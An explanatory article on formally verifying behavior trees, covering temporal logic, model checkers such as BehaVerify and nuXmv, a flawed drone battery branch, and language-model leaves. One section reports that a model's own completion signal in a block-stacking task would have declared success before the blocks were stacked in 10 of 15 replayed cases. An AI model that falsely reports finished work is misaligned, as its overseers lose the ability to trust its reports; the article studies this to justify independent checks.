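# What robotics verification of behavior trees can and cannot guarantee for language-model agents

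## Behavior trees, temporal logic and language-model leaves

A behavior tree is a control program for an agent such as a robot or a video-game character. It arranges a fixed set of actions and checks as a tree, and many times a second it works out afresh which of them to run. Engineers have deployed such trees on drones, underwater vehicles and robot arms. A tree is also regular enough that a computer can prove things about it, for example that a drone never enters a forbidden area. More recently programmers have started to put language models, neural networks that generate text, inside the trees. The methods of proof are older than that habit, and whether they still apply depends on some details of how a tree runs and what exactly a proof about it states. (An unrelated notation for writing down software requirements has the same name.)

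### From game characters to robots

Behavior trees came out of the video-game industry. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, described the program that controls that game's characters as "a hierarchical finite state machine (HFSM) or a behavior tree", with about 50 behaviors. If every behavior computes a number for its own relevance and the highest number wins, a designer can tune two or three behaviors against each other, but getting a particular order of priorities among twenty is almost impossible. The game's developers therefore reduced relevance to yes or no and put the behaviors in a list. The first behavior that can run does, and one higher up the list can interrupt it on any later tick. Today's trees contain a node that works in nearly the same way.

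The older tool was the finite state machine, a set of states, one of them active, with transitions between them. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, compare these transitions to the Goto statement of early programming languages, which transfers control without returning it. A robot that has to react to many events therefore needs many transitions, and a programmer who removes one state has to revise every transition that led to it. In a behavior tree, control passes down to a child and returns to the parent, as in a function call. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, write that N modules in a state machine allow N² transitions, each of which makes one module depend on another, while a module in a tree only has to report whether it succeeded. Adding an eleventh module to a state machine with ten raises the number of possible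 transitions from 100 to 121.

By 2022 robot programmers had been moving to behavior trees for some years. In *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022) complained that much of the literature praised the modularity of trees without measuring its benefit. They compared the effort of modifying a behavior tree and a finite state machine for a simulated robot that fetches items. According to *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024), changing n* nodes of a tree has an edit distance of 2n* regardless of the tree's size, whereas the edit distance for a fault-tolerant state machine also depends on the machine's size. A hierarchical state machine can imitate a tree and match its modularity, but drawing it takes about 36M − 3 graphical elements for M states, compared with 7M − 1 for a tree with M actions. State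 machines can do what trees can do, and Ögren and Sprague liken the choice to one between two general-purpose programming languages, made on the basis of which makes the design work smoother.

### Nodes and ticks

A tree runs in ticks. In each tick, control starts at the root, travels down the branches and comes back up. Every node it reaches returns one of three statuses to its parent: success, failure, or running, which means the work is still under way.

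Leaves are the nodes without children. An action leaf does something, such as closing a gripper, and may return any of the three statuses. A condition leaf tests something, such as whether the gripper holds a ball, and returns success or failure but never running.

The nodes above the leaves control the order of events. A sequence ("do this, then this") runs its children from left to right, stops at the first that does not succeed, and returns that child's status. It returns success only if every child succeeds. A fallback ("try this, or else that"), which many papers call a selector, also runs its children from left to right, but it stops at the first that does not fail and returns failure only if every child fails. Parallel nodes and decorators are less common. A parallel node ticks all its children and returns success once a set number of them succeed. A decorator has a single child and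 alters that child's status, for instance by swapping success and failure.

Return statuses carry little information, so nodes share everything else through a common memory called the blackboard. Variables outside the tree's control, such as the position of a goal, belong to the environment.

A behavior tree reacts quickly because each tick starts again from the root. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a robot that finds a ball, approaches it, grasps it and carries it to a bin. If somebody takes the ball out of the gripper and leaves it on the floor in plain view, then at the next tick the condition "ball found" still succeeds but "ball close" fails, so control reaches the action "approach ball" and not "approach bin". The designer did not have to specify a transition for that event. Designers can turn this reactivity off with control nodes that have memory, which record which children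 have finished and skip them on later ticks. This avoids repeated work but also skips the checks among those children.

### A drone tree, node by node

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that verifies behavior trees, uses a very small tree called the "Drunken Drone" as its running example. A drone moves towards a goal cell on a 20-by-20 grid and needs a new goal when it arrives.

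```
Drone (fallback)
├── GoalSeq (sequence)
│   ├── NeedNew (condition: is the drone on the goal cell?)
│   └── NewGoal (action: request a new goal)
└── NextAct (action: pick north, south, east or west)
```

At the start the drone and its goal are both at (0, 0). On the first tick NeedNew therefore succeeds, and NewGoal sets a blackboard variable to request another goal and returns running. GoalSeq passes "running" up, the root does the same, and control never reaches NextAct. After the tick the environment places the goal somewhere on the grid, at (2, 3) in the run that Serbinowska and colleagues trace. The second tick goes further:

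| Step | Active node | Status | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone | none yet | The root passes control to its first child |
| 2 | GoalSeq | none yet | The sequence passes control to its first child |
| 3 | NeedNew | failure | (0, 0) differs from (2, 3) |
| 4 | GoalSeq | failure | The sequence stops without running NewGoal |
| 5 | Drone | none yet | The first child failed, so the fallback tries the second |
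| 6 | NextAct | success | The action writes "north" to the blackboard |
| 7 | Drone | success | The tick ends |
| 8 | (environment) | | The drone moves to (0, 1) |

NextAct may write any of the four directions and does no planning. The tree's formal model treats this as a nondeterministic choice, which means the software that checks the tree considers all four options without assigning them probabilities.

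The example depends on two assumptions about time. First, nodes return immediately, so a leaf with a long calculation has to return running and continue it on a later tick. Second, the environment changes only between ticks, so when NeedNew compares the drone's position with the goal at step 3, the result still holds at step 6.

### Always, eventually, and on some path

A trace records the state of the drone and its goal at the end of every tick. The trace for the example above begins with the drone and goal both at (0, 0), then the goal is at (2, 3), and then the drone is at (0, 1). Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about traces. Three of its operators are enough for most purposes here. In the formulas, *home* means "the drone is on the goal cell".

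- Always, $G$. The drone stays on the grid forever: $G\,(0 \le x \le 19 \,\land\, 0 \le y \le 19)$.
- Eventually, $F$. At some point the drone is on the goal cell: $F\,\textit{home}$.
- There is a path on which, $E$. From here, some series of choices brings the drone to the goal cell: $EF\,\textit{home}$.

The third operator needs a different model of time from the other two. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single trace, and a system satisfies the formula if every one of its traces does. A formula in computation tree logic (CTL) can describe all the futures that branch off from a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* attributes the branching model to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who wanted a logic with a fixed past and an open future; CTL and its extension CTL* are now the most popular logics of this type in computer science. In CTL, every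 $G$ or $F$ follows either $A$, for "on all paths", or $E$, for "on at least one path".

One letter can change a claim completely. The drone starts on its goal, so $F\,\textit{home}$ is true from the outset and says nothing of interest. The useful claim is that the drone keeps reaching its goals, whatever state it has got into:

$$AG\,AF\,\textit{home} \qquad\text{against}\qquad AG\,EF\,\textit{home}$$

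The formula on the left requires that from every reachable state all paths lead to the goal. It is false, because NextAct might alternate between north and south forever. The formula on the right requires only that from every reachable state some path leads to the goal. It is true, because four suitable directions are always available. The tool confirms both results. LTL cannot express the formula on the right.

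A reader who sees "verified: the drone can always reach its goal" should ask whether the proof shows that the drone will reach the goal or only that it can. $AG\,EF$ means only that, under the tree, the goal stays reachable from every state the drone can get into. This can be true even if a leaf picks the wrong direction every time.

### Safety and liveness

Properties of traces come in two basic kinds. A safety property states that something bad, such as the drone entering an obstacle, never happens. A liveness property states that something good, such as the drone reaching its goal, eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this exact. It defines a property $P$ as a set of acceptable infinite traces, and $P$ holds for a program if all the program's traces are in the set.

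$P$ is a safety property if every violation happens at some identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Where $\sigma$ is a trace and $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P .$$

$P$ is a liveness property if no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever beyond repair, because some continuation still brings the good thing about:

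$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P .$$

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also note that the two need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove liveness, one shows that some measure of the remaining distance cannot shrink forever.

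A program that watches a running robot sees only finite traces. It can catch a safety violation when it happens, but it cannot conclude that a drone will never reach its goal, because a drone that has not arrived after an hour might still do so. Engineers often get round this by adding a deadline. "The drone reaches its goal within 50 ticks" is a safety property, since 50 ticks without an arrival refute it, and it is usually harder to prove than the version without a deadline. The formula $AG\,EF\,\textit{home}$ fits neither definition, because it concerns the branching of possible futures and no single trace can confirm or refute it.

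### A leaf that calls a language model

*Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) is an early account of how to put a language model into a behavior tree. In Kelley's Python library, Dendron, an action leaf reads a prompt from the blackboard, has the model generate text, and writes the text back to the blackboard. A condition leaf gives the model a multiple-choice question and returns success or failure depending on which of the listed answers the model makes most probable. Kelley's chat agent uses a condition leaf to decide when to stop. The prompt contains the last thing the user said, followed by "Is the user saying Goodbye?", and the possible answers are yes and no, which works for "Peace out!" as well as "Goodbye".

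From the parent's side nothing has changed, since the leaf still returns a status. Inside the leaf a good deal has.

NeedNew reads four whole numbers between 0 and 19, so one could list every case. Kelley's farewell test, by contrast, reads text that includes whatever the user says. The wording of the answers also matters. Kelley warns that if "computer" is on the list but the model is more likely to say "PC", the unlisted synonym takes probability from "computer", and another answer may win.

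The output is also usually a sample. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random, appends it and repeats. Kelley found that repeated calls on the same photograph of a bus stop produced slightly different wording but the same verdict. Programmers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable option, but that does not make the leaf predictable in the way that NeedNew is. Instead of sampling, the system in *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026) scores every candidate action and takes the highest, but in 46 of 120 saved situations its choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the candidates.

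Delay is also a problem. Kelley's inspection tree needed up to a minute for one pass over one image on a single graphics card. Wake and Wagle got a decision down to about an eighth of a second with a small model, but that is still not immediate for a moving robot. The leaf can return "running" while the model works, but the answer then describes the world as it was some ticks earlier.

Finally, the model may act through tools, which are functions that it calls with arguments it chooses. In *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026), the robot's tools include moving to an object and pressing a button, and each tool is a small behavior tree with checks that the model cannot switch off. Other designs give the model more freedom. A programmer writes down the effects of an ordinary action leaf in advance, but the effects of a tool call depend on arguments that are unknown until the model produces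 them.

### Three jobs for the model

Papers on "language models in behavior trees" can describe quite different systems, because the model can do three jobs, and a different part of the tree depends on the model in each.

The model can choose an action. In the drone tree, it would replace NextAct and pick the direction. Hübel and colleagues use their model this way to pick the next skill and its arguments. Wake and Wagle do the same, and show the model only the candidates that make sense at the current node. A bad choice wastes time or does harm, but the tree's conditions still test the real state afterwards.

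A language model can answer a condition, which would mean replacing NeedNew. A mistake then gives the tree false information. If the model wrongly answers that the drone has arrived, the tree drops the current goal and requests another. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes such a condition. A pattern matcher searches the model's reply, and the designer decides whether a match counts as success or failure. The engineers first tried it on counting to four, a task with a known answer, and had trouble getting meaningful results from a model as small as theirs, which had three billion parameters.

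The model can also report success itself, so that an action's return status depends on the model's output. A sequence moves on when a child returns success, so a false report starts the next step before the current one is finished. Wake and Wagle replayed 15 saved moments from a block-stacking task and found that in 10 of them the model's own completion signal would have ended the task before the blocks were stacked. Their system ignores the signal and uses a separate program to check the simulator's state.

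One call can do several of these jobs at once. For example, a yes result from Kelley's farewell test determines the outcome of a condition and also sets the blackboard variable that shuts the agent down.

### What a guarantee assumes

A proof about a behavior tree always has the form of a conditional:

$$\text{if } A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n \text{ hold, then } P \text{ holds.}$$

For the drone, $P$ might be that it stays on the grid. The assumptions include that NextAct writes one of four directions, that "north" adds one to the second coordinate except at the edge, that NeedNew succeeds exactly when the coordinates match, and that nothing moves during a tick. None of them requires NextAct to choose sensibly or consistently. A language model that picked directions erratically would still satisfy the first assumption, but one that wrote a fifth word, such as "hover", would break it. A tool call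 that moved the drone three cells would break the second, and a mistaken answer about whether the drone had arrived would break the third. Verification of a tree containing a language model therefore guarantees a property only if the model breaks none of the assumptions on which that property depends.

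## How a model checker proves a property of a tree

A model checker is a program that exhaustively searches a formal model until it either proves a given property or finds a trace that violates it. To use one on the drone, an engineer first writes assumptions about the drone and its surroundings into the model. The proof applies to the real drone only as far as those assumptions are accurate.

Biggar and Zamani (2020) wrote in *A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic* that no existing method could verify behavior trees without sacrificing their modularity, flexibility and reusability. They expressed both the tree and the property in linear temporal logic (LTL). They proved that their algorithm is sound, meaning that a tree that passes the check has the property, and that an engineer who changes one subtree can verify the change separately and still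 be sure of the whole. The framework handles only facts that are true or false, as Serbinowska and colleagues point out, so it cannot directly represent a coordinate between 0 and 19. Ingrand (2025) adds in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* that it is unclear whether a program could translate a tree into LTL automatically. Later tools translate the tree into a model with its own variables and use temporal logic only for the property.

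### A model of the tree and its surroundings

BehaVerify, the tool behind the drone example, works on a formal model called a stateful behavior tree. The dissertation *On Behavior Trees and their Verification* defines this as a behavior tree together with the environment it operates in. The blackboard is part of it too, since the leaves read and write it. Together these parts give a system of states and transitions,

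$$M = (S, S_0, R).$$

A state in $S$ gives the value of every blackboard variable and every environment variable between two ticks, and $S_0$ contains the starting states. The transition relation $R$ contains the pair $(s, s')$ whenever one tick of the tree from $s$, followed by one update of the environment, can end in $s'$. No node is active between ticks, so a state does not record an active node. Control nodes with memory need an extra variable that records which child to resume.

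The drone has six variables. The blackboard holds the chosen direction, which is one of four words or "none", and a Boolean that requests a new goal. The environment holds the coordinates of the drone and of the goal. That makes 5 × 2 × 20⁴ = 1,600,000 states, but only a little under half can arise. For example, no run leads to a state in which the drone has just moved north and is in the bottom row.

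If the drone is on its goal, the tick requests a new goal, which the environment may place on any of the 400 cells, so the state has 400 successors. If the drone is anywhere else, NextAct writes a direction, and the state has four successors. Both choices are nondeterministic, so $R$ records which states can come next, but not how often each one does.

An engineer can use such a choice to represent a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance, such as the position of the next goal, or a decision that the programmer has left open, such as the drone's direction. The checker treats both alike and follows every option in every combination. A proof that the drone always stays on the grid therefore covers all sequences of goals and all sequences of moves, including poor ones.

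The drawback is that the model may contain runs that would never happen. Unless the programmer supplies more detail, Ingrand's tool, BT2Fiacre, lets a condition leaf in the model return success or failure at any time, and an action leaf return any of the three statuses. Ingrand notes that the real world is often more constrained, so some of the violations the checker finds may be false alarms. But every trace of the running program is also a trace of the model, whatever C++ code the programmer has put inside the leaves, so a property that holds on every trace of the model also holds for the program.

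### One transition per tick

An obvious way to translate a tree for a model checker is to make one transition each time control enters a node and one more for the environment. The drone's first two ticks take 15 transitions under this naive encoding, and a tree with 100 nodes can need more than 100 for a single tick. The model also has to store which node is active and what each leaf has returned.

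BehaVerify instead calculates the result of the whole tick at once, which its developers call fastforwarding. This is possible because a tick contains no loops: each node runs at most once, in an order that the tree fixes. One can therefore write down the value of each variable after every leaf that might change it. Compilers use the same technique, under the name of static single assignment. For the drone it gives the following, where the numbers count the successive values of a variable within one tick:

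```
home  = the drone's coordinates equal the goal's

new_1 = true    if home,      otherwise new_0    (NewGoal)
act_1 = none    if home,      otherwise act_0    (NewGoal)
new_2 = false   if not home,  otherwise new_1    (NextAct)
act_2 = north, south, east or west
                if not home,  otherwise act_1    (NextAct)
```

The tree's structure appears only in the "if" conditions. NewGoal runs only if NeedNew has succeeded, and NextAct runs only if the sequence before it has failed. The environment then uses the last values. If `act_2` is north, the drone's second coordinate rises by one, up to a maximum of 19, and if `new_2` is true, the goal moves.

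The model does not need to store most of these intermediate values. It can define `new_1` by a formula, for example, because `new_1` follows from the values at the start of the tick. Only the choice of a direction needs its own variable. In general, a state holds the values at the start of the tick and one more variable for each nondeterministic choice during the tick, regardless of the number of nodes.

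Showing that this compression loses nothing important takes less proof than one might expect, because the definition of a stateful behavior tree already has one transition per tick, and fastforwarding constructs exactly that relation. Serbinowska and colleagues describe the constructed model and the definition as bisimilar, meaning that every state of one has a counterpart in the other with the same values, and whatever step either can take, the other can match. Bisimilar models satisfy the same CTL* formulas, which include all LTL and CTL formulas. The drone's four directions are still four branches, so a formula about possible futures gets the same answer as before.

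In this encoding, "next" in a property means the next tick, not the next node. An engineer interested in a value halfway through a tick has to specify which of the successive values they mean. Counterexamples are also shorter, since a violation that takes five ticks has five steps. The tool can draw each step as a picture of the tree, with every node colored by the status it returned.

### Searching for a violation

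The engineer now adds the property. Suppose it is $AG\,EF\,\textit{home}$: from every reachable state, some path leads to the goal. The checker first works out in which states $EF\,\textit{home}$ is true. It starts with the states where the drone is on its goal and repeatedly adds every state that has at least one successor in the set:

$$X_0 = \{s : \textit{home}\}, \qquad X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \{s : \text{some successor of } s \text{ is in } X_k\}.$$

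After $k$ rounds, the set contains every state from which the drone could reach its goal in $k$ moves or fewer. The longest journey on the grid, from one corner to the opposite corner, takes 38 moves, so after 38 rounds the set contains every state. No reachable state lies outside it, so the property is true.

For $AG\,AF\,\textit{home}$, which requires all paths to lead to the goal, the procedure is the same except that a state joins the set only if *all* its successors are in it. A drone one cell south of its goal would reach it by moving north but not by moving in any of the other three directions, so that state stays out, as does every other state in which the drone is not at its goal. The first round adds no states, the search stops, and the property is false.

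The checker then has to produce a trace as evidence. No finite trace can refute a liveness property, but in a finite model a trace can return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so the checker can describe it finitely as an opening stretch followed by a loop. With the goal at (2, 3), for example, the drone can move north to (0, 1) and back south to (0, 0) forever. In a shorter loop, it chooses west at (0, 0), where the edge of the grid keeps it in place and the state repeats.

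These verdicts do not conflict, because one concerns the worst series of choices and the other the best. The verdict is false for the worst series because the endless north-south run is one of the model's traces, and the model assigns no probabilities to nondeterministic choices that would make this run improbable. If the drone instead chose among the four directions at random with equal probability, it would reach the goal with probability one, since a random walk on a finite grid eventually visits every cell.

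Engineers can exclude such runs by adding a fairness assumption, which makes the checker ignore traces in which the drone neglects some option forever. The assumption must be that whenever a state recurs infinitely often, the drone takes each of the four moves from that state infinitely often. Requiring only that the drone choose each direction infinitely often is too weak, because a drone that repeatedly goes north, east, south and west meets that requirement while circling the same four cells forever.

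$AG\,EF\,\textit{home}$ is true of this model, but it may become false if a programmer replaces the arbitrary NextAct with a particular controller that also writes one of the four directions. Every trace of the new system was already a trace of the old one, so anything proved for all traces, such as staying on the grid, still holds, whereas $AG\,EF\,\textit{home}$ depends on options that the new controller may never use. For example, a controller that always writes "west" fits the old model but will never reach a goal to the east. The engineer has to check such a property again whenever somebody narrows the choices.

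BehaVerify passes its models to nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. In practice, nuXmv stores a whole set of states as a single Boolean function, in a compact form called a binary decision diagram, and calculates each round on that function rather than listing states one at a time. For LTL properties, a checker typically instead turns the negation of the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces, combines that automaton with the model, and looks for a trace that both allow.

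### Counters without an upper limit

The search through the drone's states had to end, because every round except the last adds at least one state and there are only 1.6 million to add. The same is true of any tree whose variables all have finite ranges. Such a tree is equivalent to a finite automaton, however many nodes it has, so a checker with enough time and memory can determine whether any given LTL or CTL property holds for it.

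This changes completely if the blackboard can hold whole numbers of any size. A stateful behavior tree is then as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. One way to see it is to build a counter machine, a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, `a` and `b`. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or subtracts one if the counter is above zero and jumps elsewhere if it is zero. Two counters are known to be enough to imitate any Turing machine, though extremely slowly. As a tree, the machine looks like this:

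```
Machine (fallback)
├── Line 1 (sequence)
│   ├── condition: is the current line 1?
│   └── action: add 1 to a; set the current line to 2
├── Line 2 (sequence)
│   ├── condition: is the current line 2?
│   └── action: if b is 0, set the current line to 4;
│               otherwise subtract 1 from b and set it to 3
└── ... one sequence for each further line
```

Every tick executes one instruction, so the property "eventually the current line is the last one" is true exactly if the program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so no model checker can decide every property of every tree with unbounded integers. The undecidability comes from unbounded memory that persists between ticks, not from the tree itself, which still finishes each tick in a fixed number of steps.

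Some individual properties can still be proved, even though the theorem rules out a method that always works. If a counter starts at zero and leaves only add to it, a single step of induction shows that it never becomes negative. BehaVerify's input language accepts unbounded integers and real numbers, and nuXmv has a second engine that handles them with arithmetic solvers. As Serbinowska and colleagues explain, this engine can check invariants (properties that must be true in every reachable state) and LTL properties, but not CTL properties. The user could not check $AG\,EF\,\textit{home}$ with it, and the search may never finish on the other properties. All the results they report are for variables with finite ranges.

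Integers in real programs usually have 32 bits. Their range is finite, but each integer multiplies the number of states by about 4.3 billion. Engineers therefore choose small ranges, such as 0 to 19. The proof holds only for those ranges, so a result for a 20-by-20 grid does not directly apply to a larger one.

A blackboard entry that can hold text of any length is as unbounded as an integer, because text can spell out a number. Kelley's action leaves write whatever the language model generates to the blackboard, so verifying a faithful formal model of such a tree is undecidable. Capping the text's length makes the formal model finite, but the number of possible texts is still far too large to search. A leaf that stores only one of four direction words adds no more to the formal model than NextAct does.

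### How large a tree can be

Once the ranges are finite, the remaining question is whether the search ends soon enough to be useful. Serbinowska and colleagues measured how much fastforwarding contributes by running the same tool with both encodings on a tree that they could enlarge at will. Earlier comparisons had been with a different tool, so nobody could tell whether the encoding or something else made the difference. They used a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and stopped each run after five minutes. The times are in seconds:

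| Nodes | CTL, whole tick | CTL, node by node | LTL, whole tick | LTL, node by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.54 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | over 300 |
| 519 | 0.24 | over 300 | 13.62 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 | 153.65 | over 300 |

Fastforwarding made the CTL check nearly 500 times as fast for a tree of 263 nodes. The verdicts agreed wherever the naive encoding finished. Checking LTL takes much longer than checking CTL on this benchmark, almost 70 times as long for the largest tree.

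With 263 nodes, the naive model has about 74,000 reachable states and the fastforwarded one about 770. Both numbers are small for a computer, so they do not explain the gap by themselves. The naive model also has a status variable for every leaf and a record of the active node, which allow about 2²²⁷ combinations of values, compared with 2¹⁰ for the fastforwarded model. The checker represents sets of states as functions of all these variables, and each additional variable can make the functions more complicated.

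The benchmark is easy to verify because its blackboard contains only a counter and a Boolean. For a harder case, the same team rebuilt a survey drone that Ingrand had published, with just over 30 nodes, flying in a space 61 cells long, 61 wide and 81 high. Proving that the drone stays below a certain height took 87 seconds, nearly 40 times as long as the CTL check of the tree with 2,055 nodes. They then rewrote the drone so that the blackboard, instead of memory in the control nodes, recorded the mission's progress. This reduced the reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000, and the proof took half a second. A tree's variables and nodes with memory are therefore a better first guide than its node count to whether it is small enough to verify.

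### Other tools, other logics

In BehaVerify's models, a parallel node runs its children one after another, as in the Python library BehaVerify generates code for, and a leaf cannot have a duration. Several other tools were designed to handle time and concurrency.

Users draw a tree in MoVe4BT's graphical editor, and the tool translates it into Timed CSP, a notation for processes that communicate and take time. MoVe4BT then checks LTL and timed properties. These properties cannot refer to the tree's variables, so a user can check whether a node ever succeeds but not directly whether a coordinate stays below 20.

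BT2Fiacre turns each node into a small automaton, and the automata run in parallel. Ingrand's survey drone needs 38 automata for the nodes and two for variables. The checker lists the reachable states explicitly, which for this drone meant 49 million states and 76 minutes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. Many properties can then be checked quickly, but confirming that the drone never flies above six meters took another four minutes because the checker had to go through the whole list. A tree from Nav2, a widely used navigation package for robots, produced 172 million states in 96 minutes. In return for this computation, the user gets a model that represents time explicitly and can check how long a response takes. For example, assuming every node takes one unit of time, Ingrand could prove that a "critical" battery reading leads to an attempt to land within two units.

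Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP*, also turn each node into an automaton and each edge into a set of permitted interactions between two automata. They prove the translation correct. Their tool, BT2BIP, supports LTL and invariants but not CTL or timing.

| Tool | Properties | Deadlines | Truly parallel nodes | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
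| BehaVerify | LTL, CTL, invariants | with a tick counter | no | 2,055 nodes in 2.24 s (CTL) |
| MoVe4BT | LTL, timed | yes | yes | crashed at 2,055 nodes |
| BT2Fiacre | LTL, CTL, invariants, timed | yes | yes | 172 million states in 96 minutes |
| BT2BIP | LTL, invariants | no | yes | over 5 minutes for LTL on larger trees |

The last column comes partly from BehaVerify's own developers, and its comparisons are approximate. They found MoVe4BT about 100 times slower and stopped BT2Fiacre on the survey drone after five minutes, although Ingrand got his answer after more than an hour. Each tool reads a different input format and gives the nodes a slightly different meaning. In one popular library, a plain sequence starts again from its first child on every tick, while in another it resumes at the child that was running. Serbinowska and colleagues therefore rebuilt each competitor's published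 examples as closely as they could. The large differences are probably real, but a factor of two or three would mean little.

Two older tools use different methods. *Verification of Behavior Trees using Linear Constrained Horn Clauses* (Henn, Völker and colleagues, 2022) presents ArcadeBT, which describes the tree by logical implications of the form "if this state is reachable and this step is possible, then that state is reachable". A solver looks for an invariant that satisfies all the implications and excludes the bad states. This method suits safety properties and does not in principle require variables to have finite ranges. BTCompiler, from the robotics project CARVE, translates the tree into a hierarchical state machine for NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv.

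Tools built on plain LTL still handle deadlines awkwardly, as Matheu, Puranic and colleagues (2025) point out in *BT2Automata*. They translate trees into timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks, and check them with Uppaal, a model checker for such automata. One of their tasks is to reach goal A within a time limit, then visit the charger within the limit if the battery is at 80 percent or less, and then reach goal B within the limit. BehaVerify users can count ticks on the blackboard, but a counter from 0 to 50 can multiply the number of states by 51, and ticks correspond to seconds only if they come at regular intervals.

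The tools also differ in how they connect the proof to the program that runs on the robot. Ingrand's tool runs the formal model in place of the usual engine, and CARVE generates its engine with Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. BehaVerify generates Python code for the robot and a second version in Haskell, which its developers compare with both the Python code and the nuXmv model to catch disagreements. Ingrand concedes that his translator may contain bugs, so he suggests writing down how each type of node should behave and proving that the translated model behaves that way. He did this for Nav2's recovery node, which runs a repair action when its first child fails and then tries that child again. The checker gave the expected verdict on all four statements he tried, including one that a failed repair makes the whole node fail.

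## Why a verified tree can still fail

Ingrand's survey drone passed his checks, but its behavior tree has a fault that can keep the drone flying when the battery is critical. Serbinowska and colleagues found the fault when they rebuilt the tree in BehaVerify. The tree contains no language model. Its leaves are ordinary code, and the fault is in the nodes above them.

### A battery rule that nobody had checked

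With simplified names, the relevant part of the tree looks like this:

```
Mission (reactive sequence)
├── Battery (sequence with memory)
│   ├── Check (fallback with memory)
│   │   ├── action: measure the battery, then report failure
│   │   ├── condition: the battery is not critical
│   │   └── action: land, then report failure
│   ├── condition: the battery is not critical
│   └── Recharge (fallback with memory)
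│       ├── condition: the battery is good
│       └── action: fly to the charging station
├── Localization (fallback)
└── Survey (sequence)
```

The measuring leaf always reports failure, which makes the fallback go on to its next child. If the battery is not critical, Check succeeds and the drone carries on. If it is critical, the drone lands. A reactive sequence is one without memory. The fault appears when the battery runs down in two stages:

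| Tick | Battery | What the Battery branch does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | Measures the battery, passes both "not critical" conditions, starts the flight to the charging station and returns running |
| 2 | critical | Resumes at Recharge, which continues the flight; Check does not run, so the drone neither measures its battery nor lands |

On the second tick, Mission goes back to its first child, Battery, but Battery resumes where it left off. The drone therefore will not measure its battery again until the flight ends. The tree does not apply the designer's rule that the drone should land, although flying on may be the better choice if the station is close.

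Nodes with memory save work when nothing relevant can change unnoticed. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) gives this "closed world assumption" as a typical reason for using these nodes. A battery that drains in flight, for example, violates the assumption.

Ingrand had in fact checked a rule about critical batteries. It concerned the moments when the measuring leaf had just finished:

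$$G\,(\textit{measured} \land \textit{critical} \Rightarrow F\,\textit{land})$$

The rule that Serbinowska and colleagues checked has no such restriction. It requires the landing action to run in every tick in which the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical:

$$G\,(\textit{active} \land \textit{critical} \Rightarrow \textit{land})$$

A tree that never measures its battery satisfies the first formula. The two models also seem to mean different things by "battery". In Ingrand's model, a leaf sets the variable, and he lists changes from outside the tree as a feature to add later, so the variable holds the last reading. In the recreation, the battery can become critical without being measured. Serbinowska and colleagues write that Ingrand's framework could also express their rule. In his model, though, the rule would have exposed the fault only if the battery could also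 drain on its own.

Ingrand's printed formula may have a further problem. Its brackets apply "always" only to the premise, so with the usual order of operations it means "if the battery is critical and freshly measured at *every* moment, the drone eventually lands". The battery starts out good, so the premise is false and the formula is true of any tree. His checker confirmed it in a thousandth of a second, but took 49 seconds on the version with a deadline, which does not have this defect. An engineer who gets an instant "true" on a large model should try a formula that ought to be false.

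Serbinowska and colleagues credit their discovery to fast checking and specifications that were easy to write, which let them try more properties. But somebody still has to think of each property before it can be checked.

### One name for two kinds of sequence

The battery fault depends on memory, and whether a node has memory depends on the library that runs the tree. BehaviorTree.CPP is a widely used C++ library. Its plain `Sequence` does not tick earlier children again once a child has returned running, as Faconti (2025), in *sequence_node.h File Reference*, documents. The 2017 textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren uses the same word for a node that does. Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues (2024), in *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications*, compared the names. The last column here adds PyTrees, the Python library for which BehaVerify generates code:

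| On the next tick, the node | Textbook | BehaviorTree.CPP | PyTrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts again at its first child | Sequence | ReactiveSequence | Sequence, memory off |
| resumes at the running child | Sequence with memory | Sequence | Sequence, memory on |

BehaviorTree.CPP also has a node called `SequenceWithMemory`, which is neither of these and has no counterpart in the textbook.

Serbinowska and colleagues equate a PyTrees sequence with a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, which is correct only if the programmer has turned memory off. With memory on, a PyTrees sequence resumes where it left off. PyTrees now offers sequences with and without memory, but Colledanchise and Natale found only the kind with memory in 2021, and one edition of the PyTrees documentation lists memory as on by default.

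Suppose a sequence has two children, the condition "battery above 20 percent" and the action "fly the route". If the sequence is reactive, the tree checks the condition before every step of the flight, and an engineer can prove that the drone never continues the route in a tick in which the condition has failed. If a colleague then rebuilds the tree in BehaviorTree.CPP and keeps the word "Sequence", the new tree checks the condition only once, before takeoff. The proven property no longer holds, even though the diagram looks the same and the leaves may contain the same code.

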